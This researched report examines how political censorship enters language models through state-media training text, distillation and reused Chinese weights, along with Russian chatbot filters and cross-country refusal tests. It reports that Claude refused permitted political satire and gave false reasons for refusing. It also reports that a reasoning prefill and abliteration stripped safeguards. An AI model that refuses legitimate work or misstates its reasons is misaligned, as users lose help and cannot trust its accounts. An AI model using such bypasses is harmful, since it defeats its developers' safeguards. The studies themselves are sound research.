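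The political questions should come in matched pairs about China and other countries, in both Chinese and English. Judges would need to score refusal, deflection and steering separately, and people should check a sample in each language. The harmful requests should also appear in both languages, with and without a jailbreak. Both languages also need harmless requests that only sound dangerous, because a model that refused everything would otherwise look safe.

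The harm test would also need enough prompts. With 320 prompts and a refusal rate of about 90%, the margin of error for the difference between two versions is roughly five percentage points, or somewhat less if both receive the same prompts. With a hundred prompts, a drop of that size in the refusal rate would be hard to detect.

Researchers should then repeat the tests after rounding the weights to 8 bits and after a further round of ordinary training, since a restriction that comes back was only suppressed. They could also train away harm refusals while keeping the political ones. This would show whether each restriction can remain without the other, though a company selling an uncensored model has no commercial reason to do it.

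## How political restrictions reach models built elsewhere

Companies that don't serve the public in mainland China can build models without following the Interim Measures, but those models can still pick up Beijing's positions. This can happen when a developer trains a model on Chinese web pages or on a Chinese model's answers, or builds on weights released by a Chinese company. Web text mostly passes on official framing. A Chinese model's answers and weights can also pass on refusals, though how often varies widely.

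### State media in the training text

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, looked for Chinese state media in pre-training data. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text, for long passages from 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

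About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part, which is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention Chinese leaders or political institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%. Known government or news sites supplied 12% of the matching documents, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of this text.

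OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested what five of the companies' models had memorised. They gave each model the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models correctly completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of other Chinese web text. Their training data therefore probably included state media.

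Waight and colleagues tested how such text affects a model by giving separate versions of Meta's Llama 2 13B extra pre-training, each on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, or a random sample of other Chinese web text. Every version then received standard post-training in English.

The researchers asked each version 144 questions about China in Chinese and compared its answers with those of a model without the extra text. The model retrained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time. The other two sets had weaker effects in the same direction. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles described China as a democratic country.

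A model can therefore acquire part of its political slant before post-training. Nobody trained Llama to protect the Chinese government, and post-training did not remove what it had learned from the articles. This kind of slant is neither a state-mandated restriction nor a side effect of harm-avoidance training. It could also survive an edit that removes refusals. Much of the official wording survived such an edit in Ko's abliterated Qwen model.

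The experiment probably exaggerates how strongly state media affects a commercial model. Llama was trained on the scripted articles in a concentrated block late in its training, whereas a company would mix them with a huge amount of other text. The 80% figure also measures how often one answer was more favourable than another, not by how much. A company that did extensive post-training in Chinese might correct a slant that English post-training left in place.

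Commercial models show the pattern this explanation predicts. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions asked in Chinese and English, with the answers translated into a single language. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese question about half the time. An AI judge found the same tendency in GPT-4o (84.0%), Claude Sonnet (68.8%) and Claude Opus (88.2%). These models are now old, but Waight and colleagues found the same result with the newest models available when they published.

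Some models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea when asked in Chinese, but showed no clear preference for the United States or Britain. This pattern fits the influence of Chinese state media better than a general tendency for Chinese text to be positive. A model might instead be inferring that its user is in China, as Ozerov's experiments suggest, but it would still have to learn from some source which answers such a user is supposed to want.

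This seems to happen in other countries besides China. Waight and colleagues studied 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of a particular language. The less free a country's press, the more often models described its government favourably in the local language than in English. This is only a correlation, and countries with less press freedom differ from others in many ways. The correlation held when they replaced English with Chinese or Spanish, and when they used other measures of press freedom.

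Amed and Knockel (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLM*, similarly warn that models trained on censored text are more likely to agree with the state. Training on censored text could also explain why NVIDIA's model favours Beijing more in Simplified characters than in Traditional ones.

None of this work shows that models learn to refuse from web text. A model can learn from a news article to call Taiwan a province of China, but the article contains no example of an assistant declining to answer. For the same reason, a model is unlikely to learn from state media to withhold bomb-making instructions, so web text probably passes on political framing but not harm avoidance.

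### Training on a Chinese model's answers

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher". If the teacher's answers include refusals or official statements, the student can copy them directly.

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that DeepSeek-R1 censored. They removed those that any of three American models flagged as unsafe, to exclude prompts that models refuse because they are harmful. R1 skipped its reasoning and gave a stock positive answer about China to 97.3% of the remaining prompts, and openly refused the other 2.7%.

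DeepSeek also released six smaller models that it trained on about 800,000 samples from R1. These models censored only 0.15–0.30% of the same prompts, mostly those about Tiananmen, so at first sight the training seems to have transferred almost none of R1's political restriction.

But three of these six models refused at least a quarter of Cyberey and Evans's political prompts, and Rager and colleagues found many forbidden Chinese topics in the largest of the six. The two studies used different prompts, and some of Cyberey and Evans's may have been harmful enough for any model to refuse. That possibility can't explain why the models skipped their reasoning much more often on political prompts than on harmful ones.

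Formatting could also explain the very low censorship rates in the smaller distilled models. Naseh and colleagues found that starting R1's reasoning with the words "Okay, the user is asking" removed the censorship from 97.86% of the prompts. Software that automatically opened the reasoning section in the smaller models could have had a similar effect. The low rates are therefore weak evidence that these models did not inherit DeepSeek's restriction.

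Three experiments have since tested more directly whether models inherit political restrictions. Naseh and colleagues added R1's answers about Taiwan to a small set of reasoning examples. Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, tested whether a student model could inherit the restriction from answers unrelated to China. The American company CTGT ran the same kind of test with a narrower set of financial tasks. Its founder, cgorlla, describes it in the forum post *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*.

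| | Naseh and colleagues | Conmy | CTGT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3.5-9B | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| Student | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B, before post-training | OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B |
| Training data | 1,000 reasoning examples and 30 about Taiwan | Answers to about 20,000 general prompts | A few hundred examples about finance |
| Result | Censored 95.5% of 200 new questions about Taiwan | Denied about 35% of documented facts that Beijing disputes | Treated questions about China almost exactly as before |

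Naseh and colleagues found that training a student model on just ten Taiwan examples produced a censorship rate of 82%, and ten with a stock refusal in place of R1's answer produced 98.5%. Distillation can therefore pass on both official framing and refusals. The student also began to censor other political topics and to answer science questions without reasoning, but its scores on maths and science tests hardly changed. A developer who checked only those scores would not notice the restriction. However, the student was an Alibaba model, so the new examples may have strengthened an existing tendency to censor.

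Conmy's result is more surprising because the training data contained almost nothing about China. A classifier flagged only four of the 20,000 prompts as sensitive, and Conmy removed those. The student still denied about 35% of the facts in a test of 90 questions, compared with 44% for its teacher and about 1% for Llama before the training. The comparison with Llama may exaggerate the training's effect, since a model without post-training might deny few facts because it is bad at answering questions. Conmy also notes that general political content that didn't mention China may have been responsible.

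In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from data that seems unrelated to it. This usually happens only when the two models share starting weights, and Qwen and Llama do not. Conmy leaves open what caused the transfer.

CTGT's student models did not inherit DeepSeek's restriction. CTGT compared answers to 152 pairs of prompts, such as a China-related prompt about the Great Leap Forward and a control prompt about the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. Four AI judges scored the answers from 0 to 100. On the core political pairs, DeepSeek's scores for the China-related and control prompts differed by 45 points. Each student's gap was within one point of the gap for the OpenAI model it was based on.

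Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* presents this as evidence against a leading US government concern, that Chinese models could spread Beijing's views. The finding suggests that a bank could train a finance model on DeepSeek's calculations without also passing on its views on Taiwan. But it is limited evidence about distillation in general, because CTGT used far fewer examples than Conmy, all from one narrow field, and its student had already been through OpenAI's post-training. Any of these differences could explain why only Conmy found inheritance. Gorlla, CTGT's founder, also expects transfer to be more likely when the student belongs to a Chinese model family.

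Deleting sensitive data did not stop Conmy's student model from denying facts, but adding honest answers largely did. Conmy wrote 660 prompts about China, had Google's Gemma answer them, and added the answers to the training data. The student then denied only about 5% of the facts, compared with 48% when Qwen answered the same prompts.

None of the three experiments measured whether the students also inherited harm refusals. The most relevant evidence concerns the loss of such refusals. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) weakened the harm refusals of a Llama 2 and a Qwen2.5 chat model by changing their activations, then trained students only on harmless data from these teachers. The students' refusals also weakened, although with Llama 2 this happened only once the teacher's refusals had been weakened past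 a certain point.

A model could thus pick up a teacher model's tendency to comply with harmful requests without its developer seeing any harmful examples. This is a risk for models trained on DeepSeek's outputs, because CAISI found that DeepSeek's harm safeguards were weak. It is unclear whether the effect would be as strong between different model families.

### Building on released weights

A company that adapts a Chinese model starts with any political restrictions in its weights. In *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, Ito and Takaguchi (2025) found 19 open models that six Japanese companies had built from Qwen or DeepSeek models by July 2025. Companies in Japan often choose Qwen because it handles Japanese well and its licence allows commercial use.

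Ito and Takaguchi tested four of these models, along with 17 Chinese models and four versions of Llama. They asked 300 questions in Simplified Chinese from a practice test for China's safety standard, covering subversion, national security and separatism. They then searched the answers for phrases such as "I cannot answer" or "As an AI language model". The Chinese models used such phrases in 40.7% of their answers, the Japanese ones in 11.7% and Llama in 5.8%.

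The four Japanese models varied widely. Two never used these phrases, one used them in 11% of its answers, and one in 35.7%, close to the average for the Chinese models. The last two also repeated official positions. One called Taiwan "an inseparable part of China", and the other called the Uyghur independence movement illegal and violent. Both refusals and framing can therefore persist after a foreign company retrains released weights.

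The developers had continued training all four models on Japanese text, so that step alone can't explain the differences, but the starting point might. A developer can start with a base model, which hasn't been through post-training, or with a version that has, which Alibaba labels "Instruct". The 19 Japanese models include some built on each. A model built on a base model would normally inherit fewer refusals.

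Starting from a base model does not reliably avoid the restriction, however. Conmy found that the base version of Qwen3.5-9B already censored topics sensitive in China. The model also identified itself as Qwen unusually often, which suggests that Alibaba had mixed chat transcripts into its earlier training. If so, pre-training and post-training are less distinct in newer models, and a foreign developer can't assume that a base model has had no political training.

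The Japanese results are also hard to interpret because many of the questions were harmful in any country. One was about how to use false information to build support for Uyghur independence. Llama 2 13B, which was not subject to a Chinese mandate, used the listed refusal phrases in 21.3% of its answers. A Japanese model that never used them may have lost its general harm avoidance as well as its political restriction, or may never have had either. It might also have refused in other words, though Ito and Takaguchi's own reading confirmed that these two models were less political.

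Qi and colleagues showed that ordinary retraining can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests. A company that adapts a Chinese model to its own language could therefore keep the official framing but lose some of the protection against harm. Researchers would have to test the original and adapted models on both political and clearly nonpolitical harmful requests to find out.

How much censorship a user notices in the adapted model also depends on the language and the task. When Naseh and colleagues translated their prompts, R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. It showed no censorship when they asked it to summarise or translate sensitive articles. Conmy found that MiniMax M3, another Chinese model, was surprisingly honest in English but censored far more in Mandarin. A company that tests a model only in English, or only on its intended task, could easily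 miss the censorship the model has inherited.

American companies build on Chinese weights too. Semafor reports that the coding company Cursor faced criticism in March 2026 for basing its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi 2.5. The Perplexity decision model that Hirundo tested is based on Qwen.

US companies that use Chinese models increasingly customise them or distil them into new models, according to Semafor. Gorlla says that financial firms and others in regulated industries have hesitated, partly because they fear that inherited censorship could skew answers on subjects such as risk in China's property sector. None of this shows how often the finished products give politically slanted answers, and users may rarely ask a coding tool about politics.

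### Answers about other countries

A company might expect an inherited restriction to matter only when a user asks about China. CEIAS tested this in April 2026 by putting the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories to four Chinese models. The topics ranged from food and geography to protests and press freedom. An AI judge flagged answers in which material about China had replaced much of the material about the country in question. The table gives the share of flagged answers on the ten most affected topics:

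| Model | Asked in English | Asked in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | About 14% | About 14% |

When asked how Australia views the international order, for example, Kimi soon turned to the Communist Party's leadership and China's commitment to peace. Such answers depended more on the topic than on the country, and a country's relations with Beijing made little difference. This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that Chinese models refuse far more requests about China, but the two studies measured different things. Liu and colleagues asked for help with political activities and counted refusals, while CEIAS asked factual questions and counted official statements. A model's refusals could easily depend on the country even if its framing depends on the topic.

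Taiwan was an exception. The models gave heavily censored answers to 81% of the questions about it, including some about harmless subjects. Qwen's answer about Taiwanese food began with the statement that Taiwan belongs to China.

These results concern the original Chinese models, so they don't show how much of this behaviour remains after a foreign company adapts one. CEIAS also reached the models through OpenRouter, where the companies that run them may add their own instructions, so some of the behaviour may come from those instructions rather than the weights. If it is in the weights, an Estonian newspaper that built a research tool on Kimi could get Beijing's talking points in answers about human rights in Estonia.

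### Influence beyond a law's territory

Alibaba had to make its models acceptable for the Chinese market, and then allowed developers everywhere to build on them. As a result, a Chinese rule affected answers in Japan, where it has no legal force. No Chinese regulator required the Japanese companies to protect Beijing's position on Taiwan, and they had no obvious reason to want their models to do so.

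State media has a similar effect without any AI regulation. The Chinese government controlled the press long before chatbots existed, and wrote its articles to influence people. Waight and colleagues believe these articles have so far affected language models unintentionally, but warn that governments now have a reason to publish text in order to influence models. Even if China repealed the Interim Measures, developers would still be training models on millions of documents that repeat its official positions.

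Other countries can't fully prevent this influence by restricting Chinese models. A ban could keep out the refusals and official framing in those models' weights. It would not affect an American model that learned Beijing's framing from web pages, and it might not cover one that learned from a Chinese model's answers. It can also be hard to tell from a product's name where its weights came from. Ito and Takaguchi report that some models built on Chinese weights were registered as "domestic base models" in projects run by the Japanese government.

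## Rules and model behaviour in other countries

Russia is the closest comparison to China because it restricts political speech by law and has its own language models, some with downloadable weights. For other countries with strict speech laws, the best evidence comes from models developed elsewhere, which sometimes refuse to criticise those countries' rulers even though no known rule requires the developers to block such criticism.

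### What Russian law asks of a model

Russia's political restrictions on chatbots come mainly from laws written for people. Public opposition to the war in Ukraine has been a crime since March 2022, with sentences of up to 15 years (*TildeOpen LLM*, 2026). In 2024 Alexander Kraynov, head of AI development at the technology company Yandex, hinted that a chatbot answer the Kremlin considered wrong could lead to prosecution (The Moscow Times, *Russia’s Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions*, 2024).

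The official in that headline, Valery Fadeyev, chairs the Presidential Human Rights Council. He complained that Russian chatbots would not discuss the status of the Donetsk and Luhansk regions or the massacre of civilians in Bucha, while ChatGPT at least gave both sides. Refusing was apparently safer for the companies, even though some officials wanted an answer.

Russia's first federal AI law, which Vladimir Putin signed in July 2026, covers models with at least one billion parameters and creates two categories, "sovereign" and "national". Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) explains that a model in either category must come from a Russian-controlled developer and run in Russian-owned data centres in Russia. The state must also confirm that the model complies with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". A sovereign model must be Russian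 at every stage of development, while a national one may use foreign components under an open licence. According to Meduza's *Russia’s State Duma passes law regulating AI* (2026), an industry source said that the model from Sberbank, a state-controlled bank, meets the sovereign criteria and Yandex's meets the national criteria.

The values check is voluntary, but a developer that passes it gains access to state support and government contracts (BFM.ru, *В России ИИ можно будет проверить на духовность и нравственность*, 2026). The law doesn't prohibit other models, including foreign ones (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, 2026). However, the government may decide that only sovereign or national models can be used for certain purposes, probably starting with state information systems. Existing systems that keep their data in Russia have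 until September 2032 to switch. A company that skipped the check could keep operating but might lose some of its largest customers.

The law contains no list of forbidden questions. The Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* expects developers to restrict more than the law requires, because they must convince the state that their models follow existing speech laws and a vague set of values. Liu and colleagues expect the same of Chinese developers.

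Russia's check of AI models against traditional values is due to begin in March 2027, so nobody can measure its effects yet. TV Rain's *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026) describes the draft procedure. An institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences would ask each model test questions and compare the answers with reference material, partly by using other AI models as judges. It would update and publish the questions no more than once a year. Outsiders could then see what the state tests, which is difficult in China, but Russian developers could also train their models on the questions and pass without changing much else.

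The draft requires developers to give the Russian institute unlimited access to the model's API, the interface through which other software uses it. China's standard tests a model's output before any filtering, but the Russian institute might test through an API that includes the provider's filters. A developer could then pass with an unrestricted model and a strict filter. The final rules may close this gap.

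### What Russian chatbots refuse to discuss

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 models from Russia, China and Western countries to describe 2,371 political figures, using whichever of the six official United Nations languages each model supported. Only 3.3% of the 156,486 answers were refusals, but the rates for Sberbank's GigaChat and Yandex's YandexGPT were much higher. Both refused very often in Russian and refused more questions about people born in Russia than about people from anywhere else.

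This pattern fits a restriction aimed at a domestic audience, but it doesn't prove that the law requires one. With its default safety filters on, Google's Gemini refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries, although no American law requires this. Some of the refusals that Noels and colleagues counted may also have been accurate statements that the model lacked information about the person.

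To find out where refusals came from, Noels and colleagues separated error messages and stock replies from refusals that the model itself seemed to have written. They counted a refusal as a stock reply if the same text appeared in answers to clearly different questions. GigaChat and YandexGPT both gave stock replies, which suggests that a filter outside the model had replaced the answer. YandexGPT also wrote many refusals of its own, so filtering may not explain all of its behaviour. A model can also learn to repeat a fixed sentence, so stock replies are evidence of an outside filter but not proof.

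Meduza's *‘Certain topics are temporarily restricted’* (2025) reports an informal test from January 2025 that gives stronger signs of a filter. GigaChat gave a stock refusal when asked what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, but when asked about the "Tank Man" photograph, it described the protests and the army's killing of civilians. It evidently had the information, and the wording of the question seems to have determined whether GigaChat shared it. When asked how the opposition politician Alexey Navalny died, GigaChat told the user to try again in an hour. In another reply, it told the user to log in. These messages look like part of the service, since a model's weights can't enforce a waiting period or check an account.

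Russian law gives GigaChat no obvious reason to avoid Tiananmen. Sberbank may have wanted to avoid offending a friendly government, or it may have blocked anything that looked politically sensitive. The Russian image generator Kandinsky also seems to have blocked topics crudely. *Generic visuality of war?* (2025) found that it rejected 49% of prompts about the war in Ukraine, while the American generator Midjourney rejected none. Kandinsky even rejected prompts about Ukrainian cities being "liberated" by Russia, the Kremlin's own term. The Chinese models that refused to help citizens support official policies behaved similarly.

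Later tests found chatbots repeating official narratives as well as refusing questions. Policy Genome put seven questions based on Russian disinformation to six chatbots, including Yandex's assistant Alice (Euronews, 2026). Alice refused the questions in English, so an English-only test would have missed the propaganda it gave in Russian. In Russian, it said that Ukraine had started the war and that the Bucha massacre was staged, according to Policy Genome's founder, Samokhodskyi, in *I tested Russia's AI*.

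Samokhodskyi concludes that Alice has the correct information and that its developer trained it to give false answers. The test supports the first claim better than the second. Alice once wrote a factual answer about Bucha and then replaced it with a refusal, which shows that the model could produce the facts and suggests that a filter removed them. The false answers in Russian could come from training, but also from hidden instructions or Russian websites that the assistant had searched.

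Alice and GigaChat still refuse even innocent questions about Putin, according to the researcher Anna Ryzhova in Meduza's *Ethics abroad, control at home* (2026). These refusals may not satisfy the government for long. The article also reports that the Kremlin official Boris Rapoport called in December 2026 for the state to quickly build its preferred ideology into AI. Making a chatbot argue for an ideology takes suitable training or instructions, not just a filter that blocks answers.

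### GigaChat without its filter

Sberbank has released some GigaChat models for anyone to download. *GigaChat Family* (2025), a paper by the developers, announces three open releases. It says the API includes a "censorship filter" against inappropriate content, but downloaded copies run without it.

Iva, in *Iva’s Shortform*, describes a quick test of a larger open release, GigaChat 3, which has 702 billion parameters. Iva ran the weights separately from Sberbank's service and asked 21 questions that are politically sensitive in Russia. For comparison, Iva asked Alibaba's Qwen3-235B about sensitive Chinese topics and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o both sets of questions. "Biased" in the table means biased towards the Russian government or the Chinese Communist Party:

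| Model | Questions about | Asked in English | Asked in Russian or Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat 3 | Russia | 2 refusals | 3 refusals, 3 biased answers |
| GPT-4o | Russia | 1 biased answer | 3 biased answers |
| Qwen3-235B | China | 1 refusal, 19 biased answers | 2 refusals, 19 biased answers |
| GPT-4o | China | 4 biased answers | 9 biased answers |

Iva concludes that GigaChat has some pro-Russian bias, though far less than Qwen's bias towards the Chinese Communist Party. Even this conclusion may overstate GigaChat's bias, because GPT-4o gave as many biased answers in Russian. GigaChat's few refusals are the only sign that Sberbank's weights are more restricted than an American model's.

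The test is small, and Anthropic's Claude both wrote the questions and judged the answers. The questions about China may also have been more likely to draw out bias, since GPT-4o did worse on them too. But the difference between 3 and 19 biased answers is too large for these problems to explain easily.

Together with the stock replies, this result suggests that Sberbank puts most of GigaChat's political restrictions in the service and few in the weights. The evidence comes from different versions of GigaChat, so a better test would put the same questions to one version with and without the filter. It would also include harmful requests, which Iva did not test. If the unfiltered model reliably refused to help with weapons but answered freely about Putin, that would be clear evidence that GigaChat's harm avoidance is in the weights and its political restrictions are in the service.

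Russian officials have also favoured filters. The Atlantic Council reports that Alexander Shoitov, a deputy minister whose ministry drafted the AI law, wanted censorship both when a user asks a question and when the model answers. This preference and the lack of a Chinese-style test of direct output could together explain why Sberbank's weights are less restricted than Alibaba's. Sberbank may also have put less effort into political training or done it less well.

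### Models adapted for other governments

Sberbank hopes to sell GigaChat abroad as a model that each government can adapt. Its first deputy chief executive, Alexander Vedyakhin, says partners can download the model themselves but often lack the specialists to stop it from generating content their country considers undesirable, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Says Its AI Lacks the Brains but Excels at Traditional Values*. He sees strong demand for this work in poorer countries that want their own AI but can't afford to build it.

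In such a sale, the buyer would choose the political restrictions and the seller would implement them. Lightly restricted weights would suit this business because the seller would have less to remove before adding another country's rules. The Atlantic Council notes that Russia's law doesn't specify whether a foreign government would get a copy of the model or only access to a service in Russia. A buyer with a copy could later change or remove the restrictions, but Sberbank would control the filters on a service.

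Foreign restrictions could also enter Russia through imported models. Russia's rules for national models allow foreign components under an open licence, so a Russian developer could presumably start from Chinese weights and inherit some of Beijing's framing. Russia's values check might not detect this unless its questions covered subjects such as Taiwan.

Adapting a model to a country does not reliably give it that country's political outlook. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) compared four open models that share a base model but were adapted for different language communities. It tested them in Ukrainian, Russian and English on ten disputed wartime narratives, such as the claims that Russians and Ukrainians are "one people" and that the atrocities in Bucha and Mariupol did not happen. The paper calls language an "ideological switch" and warns against assuming that a model adapted for Ukrainians will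 resist Russian propaganda.

The training text may be part of the reason. *TildeOpen LLM* argues that Russian web pages about the war mostly reflect the state's view because the law punishes people who publish a different one. The model's developers therefore filtered Russian-language data more strictly, by topic as well as by website. So Russian criminal law can influence any model trained on Russian web pages, much as Chinese state media influences models trained on Chinese ones.

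### Foreign models that follow local speech laws

In March 2026 the Oversight Board tested whether models treat criticism of a government differently when local law punishes it. It chose five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't have or don't enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The Board asked ten models to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about four targets in each place, including the head of state and the government.

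The average refusal rates of 34% for the restrictive places and 14% for the permissive ones hide large differences between models:

| Model | Refused about permissive places | Refused about restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
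| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Google made Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and faces the same laws for both, so their different results must come from something other than its legal duties, such as a difference in training. The cloud providers' optional filters can't explain the difference either, because the Oversight Board had switched them off.

The results for protest flyers about named leaders show how uneven the restrictions are. The Oversight Board asked for each flyer five times:

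| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused | Gemini 3 Pro refused | Llama 4 Maverick refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping, China | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| King Vajiralongkorn, Thailand | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Turkey | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Lai Ching-te, Taiwan | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Shigeru Ishiba, Japan | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gabriel Boric, Chile | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Donald Trump, United States | 0 | 0 | 0 |
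| King Charles III, United Kingdom | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini and Llama also refused all five requests about King Sihamoni of Cambodia. For almost every request about the Thai and Cambodian monarchs, Gemini's reasoning mentioned criminal penalties or lèse-majesté, the crime of insulting a monarch. In one reply, it wrote that it could not produce anything that "violates lèse-majesté laws". Llama once wrote that criticism of leaders could be illegal in some places, including China.

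Other explanations the models gave for refusing were plainly false. Claude said it would not criticise Xi "or any other political leader", yet it wrote every flyer requested about Trump and King Charles. The Oversight Board warns that a model's stated reasons don't reliably show why it refused. Gemini's references to lèse-majesté show that it associates the request with the law, but they don't show that Google trained it to enforce that law.

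A country's laws also don't predict refusals very well. Turkey enforces its laws against criticising the authorities, but Gemini and Llama wrote every flyer requested about Erdoğan. Taiwan protects political speech, but Claude refused 47.5% of requests for critical material about Taiwan's leaders and institutions, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. Claude may associate Taiwan with political danger because of the dispute with China.

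### Legal duty or caution

The Oversight Board calls this pattern a possible "censorship-by-proxy". In *An Export We Don't Want*, Board member Suzor argues that the models carry repressive governments' speech restrictions to everyone who uses them. The Board gives the example of demonstrators in Brisbane who find that a model won't make a flyer for their legal protest against events in China or Saudi Arabia.

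The experiment did not test that situation because, although the requests came from Australia, each flyer prompt began by placing the protest in the country being criticised. Someone holding a flyer that insults the king at a protest in Thailand could go to prison, so harm-avoidance training might lead a model to refuse. A better test would place some of the protests against the Thai king in Brisbane. If the refusals stopped, that would suggest they were due to the law or danger in Thailand. Any that continued would suggest a restriction on the subject itself.

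The limerick prompts are closer to the Brisbane case because they did not mention a protest. Models refused them less often than the flyer prompts, which is consistent with both concern about danger and Liu and colleagues' finding that organising triggers refusals.

Answers to the Oversight Board's opinion questions also suggest concern for the user. The Board asked models whether there were good reasons to join a protest against each target. When models said no, they mentioned risk in 57% of cases for restrictive places and 12% for permissive ones. DeepSeek's models treated the company's home country differently. Whenever they answered a question about protesting against a Chinese target, they advised against it.

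Harm-avoidance training can produce the same refusals as a legal mandate. The Oversight Board notes that all six developers tell users not to break local laws. If a developer trains a model to decline illegal requests, the model may refuse to help someone insult the Thai king just as it would refuse to help with fraud. The training would then enforce a law that protects a ruler, even if no Thai official had ever contacted the developer. *Blind Refusal* similarly found that models often refused to help people get around rules that were clearly unjust.

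This would still be the developer's voluntary choice, since Thailand had not required it, but a user who can't get a flyer would be affected just as if the state had mandated the restriction. Because Llama 4 Maverick is an open-weight model, anyone who downloads it may receive this restriction along with its ordinary safeguards.

The other possibility is that a government did pressure a developer. The Oversight Board recommends that companies publish and explain government requests that affect their models, which would help outsiders tell the difference. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* that Meta declined *Fortune*’s request for comment on the findings, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond.

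The Oversight Board also asked the models for content that justified violence against the same targets or joked about it. On average, the models refused 94% of these requests about permissive places and 92% about restrictive ones. These refusals hardly depended on the country, whereas political refusals depended strongly on it. In Llama 4 Maverick, which refused 91% of the requests about violence overall, this contrast suggests that different features of a request trigger the two kinds of refusal.

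However, these refusal rates were so close to 100% that they left little room for a difference between countries. Grok 4 Fast, which refused less often, refused 61% of violent requests about permissive places and 89% of those about restrictive ones, even though it never refused to write a critical flyer or limerick. The country can therefore also affect how a model responds to violent requests, at least when the model doesn't refuse almost all of them.

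### Bans, purchasing conditions and platform duties

A ban on certain speech puts the most pressure on a developer, because one forbidden answer could lead to punishment. Russia's laws on speech about the war and Germany's ban on Holocaust denial are both examples, but Germany's ban protects a persecuted group and the memory of its murdered members, while Russia's laws protect the state and its army.

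Many developers would train their models not to write Holocaust denial even if no law required it, because denial spreads hatred against Jews. A refusal would then satisfy both German law and the developer's own harm policy, and an auditor couldn't tell from the answer which one caused it. The auditor could learn more by also asking the model to deny atrocities that German law doesn't cover. If the model refused both requests, there would be no evidence of a separate legal restriction. If it refused only Holocaust denial, the law would be a more plausible cause, although the model might also have seen many more examples of that subject in training.

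A purchasing condition gives developers more choice than a ban. A US executive order of July 2025 made ideological neutrality a condition for language models that federal agencies buy, but the order doesn't stop companies from offering politically slanted models to the public. Russia's values check similarly controls access to state support and contracts, but it could become nearly compulsory if the government reserved many uses for approved models.

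If a developer trains a single model for both the government and the public, such a condition would affect all its users, and anyone who downloaded the weights if they were released. The developer could instead leave the public version unchanged by using hidden instructions or a filter only for its government customers. An auditor could check whether the two versions differ by asking them the same political questions.

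A law that imposes duties on platforms may not affect how a model behaves. The Russian law requires websites with more than 500,000 daily Russian users to let people label audio and video made with AI, but Pepeliaev Group describes labelling as the user's right. A platform can comply by adding a button, without the developer changing the model's answers.

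## What "alignment" means when the law sets part of a model's behaviour

Developers use the word "alignment" for much of the post-training that produces refusals. Whether a political restriction counts as alignment depends on whose aims the model should serve, and people give at least four answers. The answer also affects evaluation, since a tester would score a model's silence about Tiananmen as a success if they count obedience to the state as alignment and as a failure if they don't.

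### Following whoever sets the aims

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of alignment. An intent-aligned system does what its principal (the person or organisation it works for) wants. A value-aligned system also keeps to ethical limits, which its developer usually chooses. A law-aligned system keeps to legal limits instead.

Intent-alignment doesn't depend on whether the principal's aims are good. O'Keefe and colleagues quote an example from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which Kim Jong-un uses perfect alignment techniques to train AI systems that help him watch and crush dissidents. If alignment just means intent-alignment, a company that successfully trains its model to avoid discussing Tiananmen has aligned the model.

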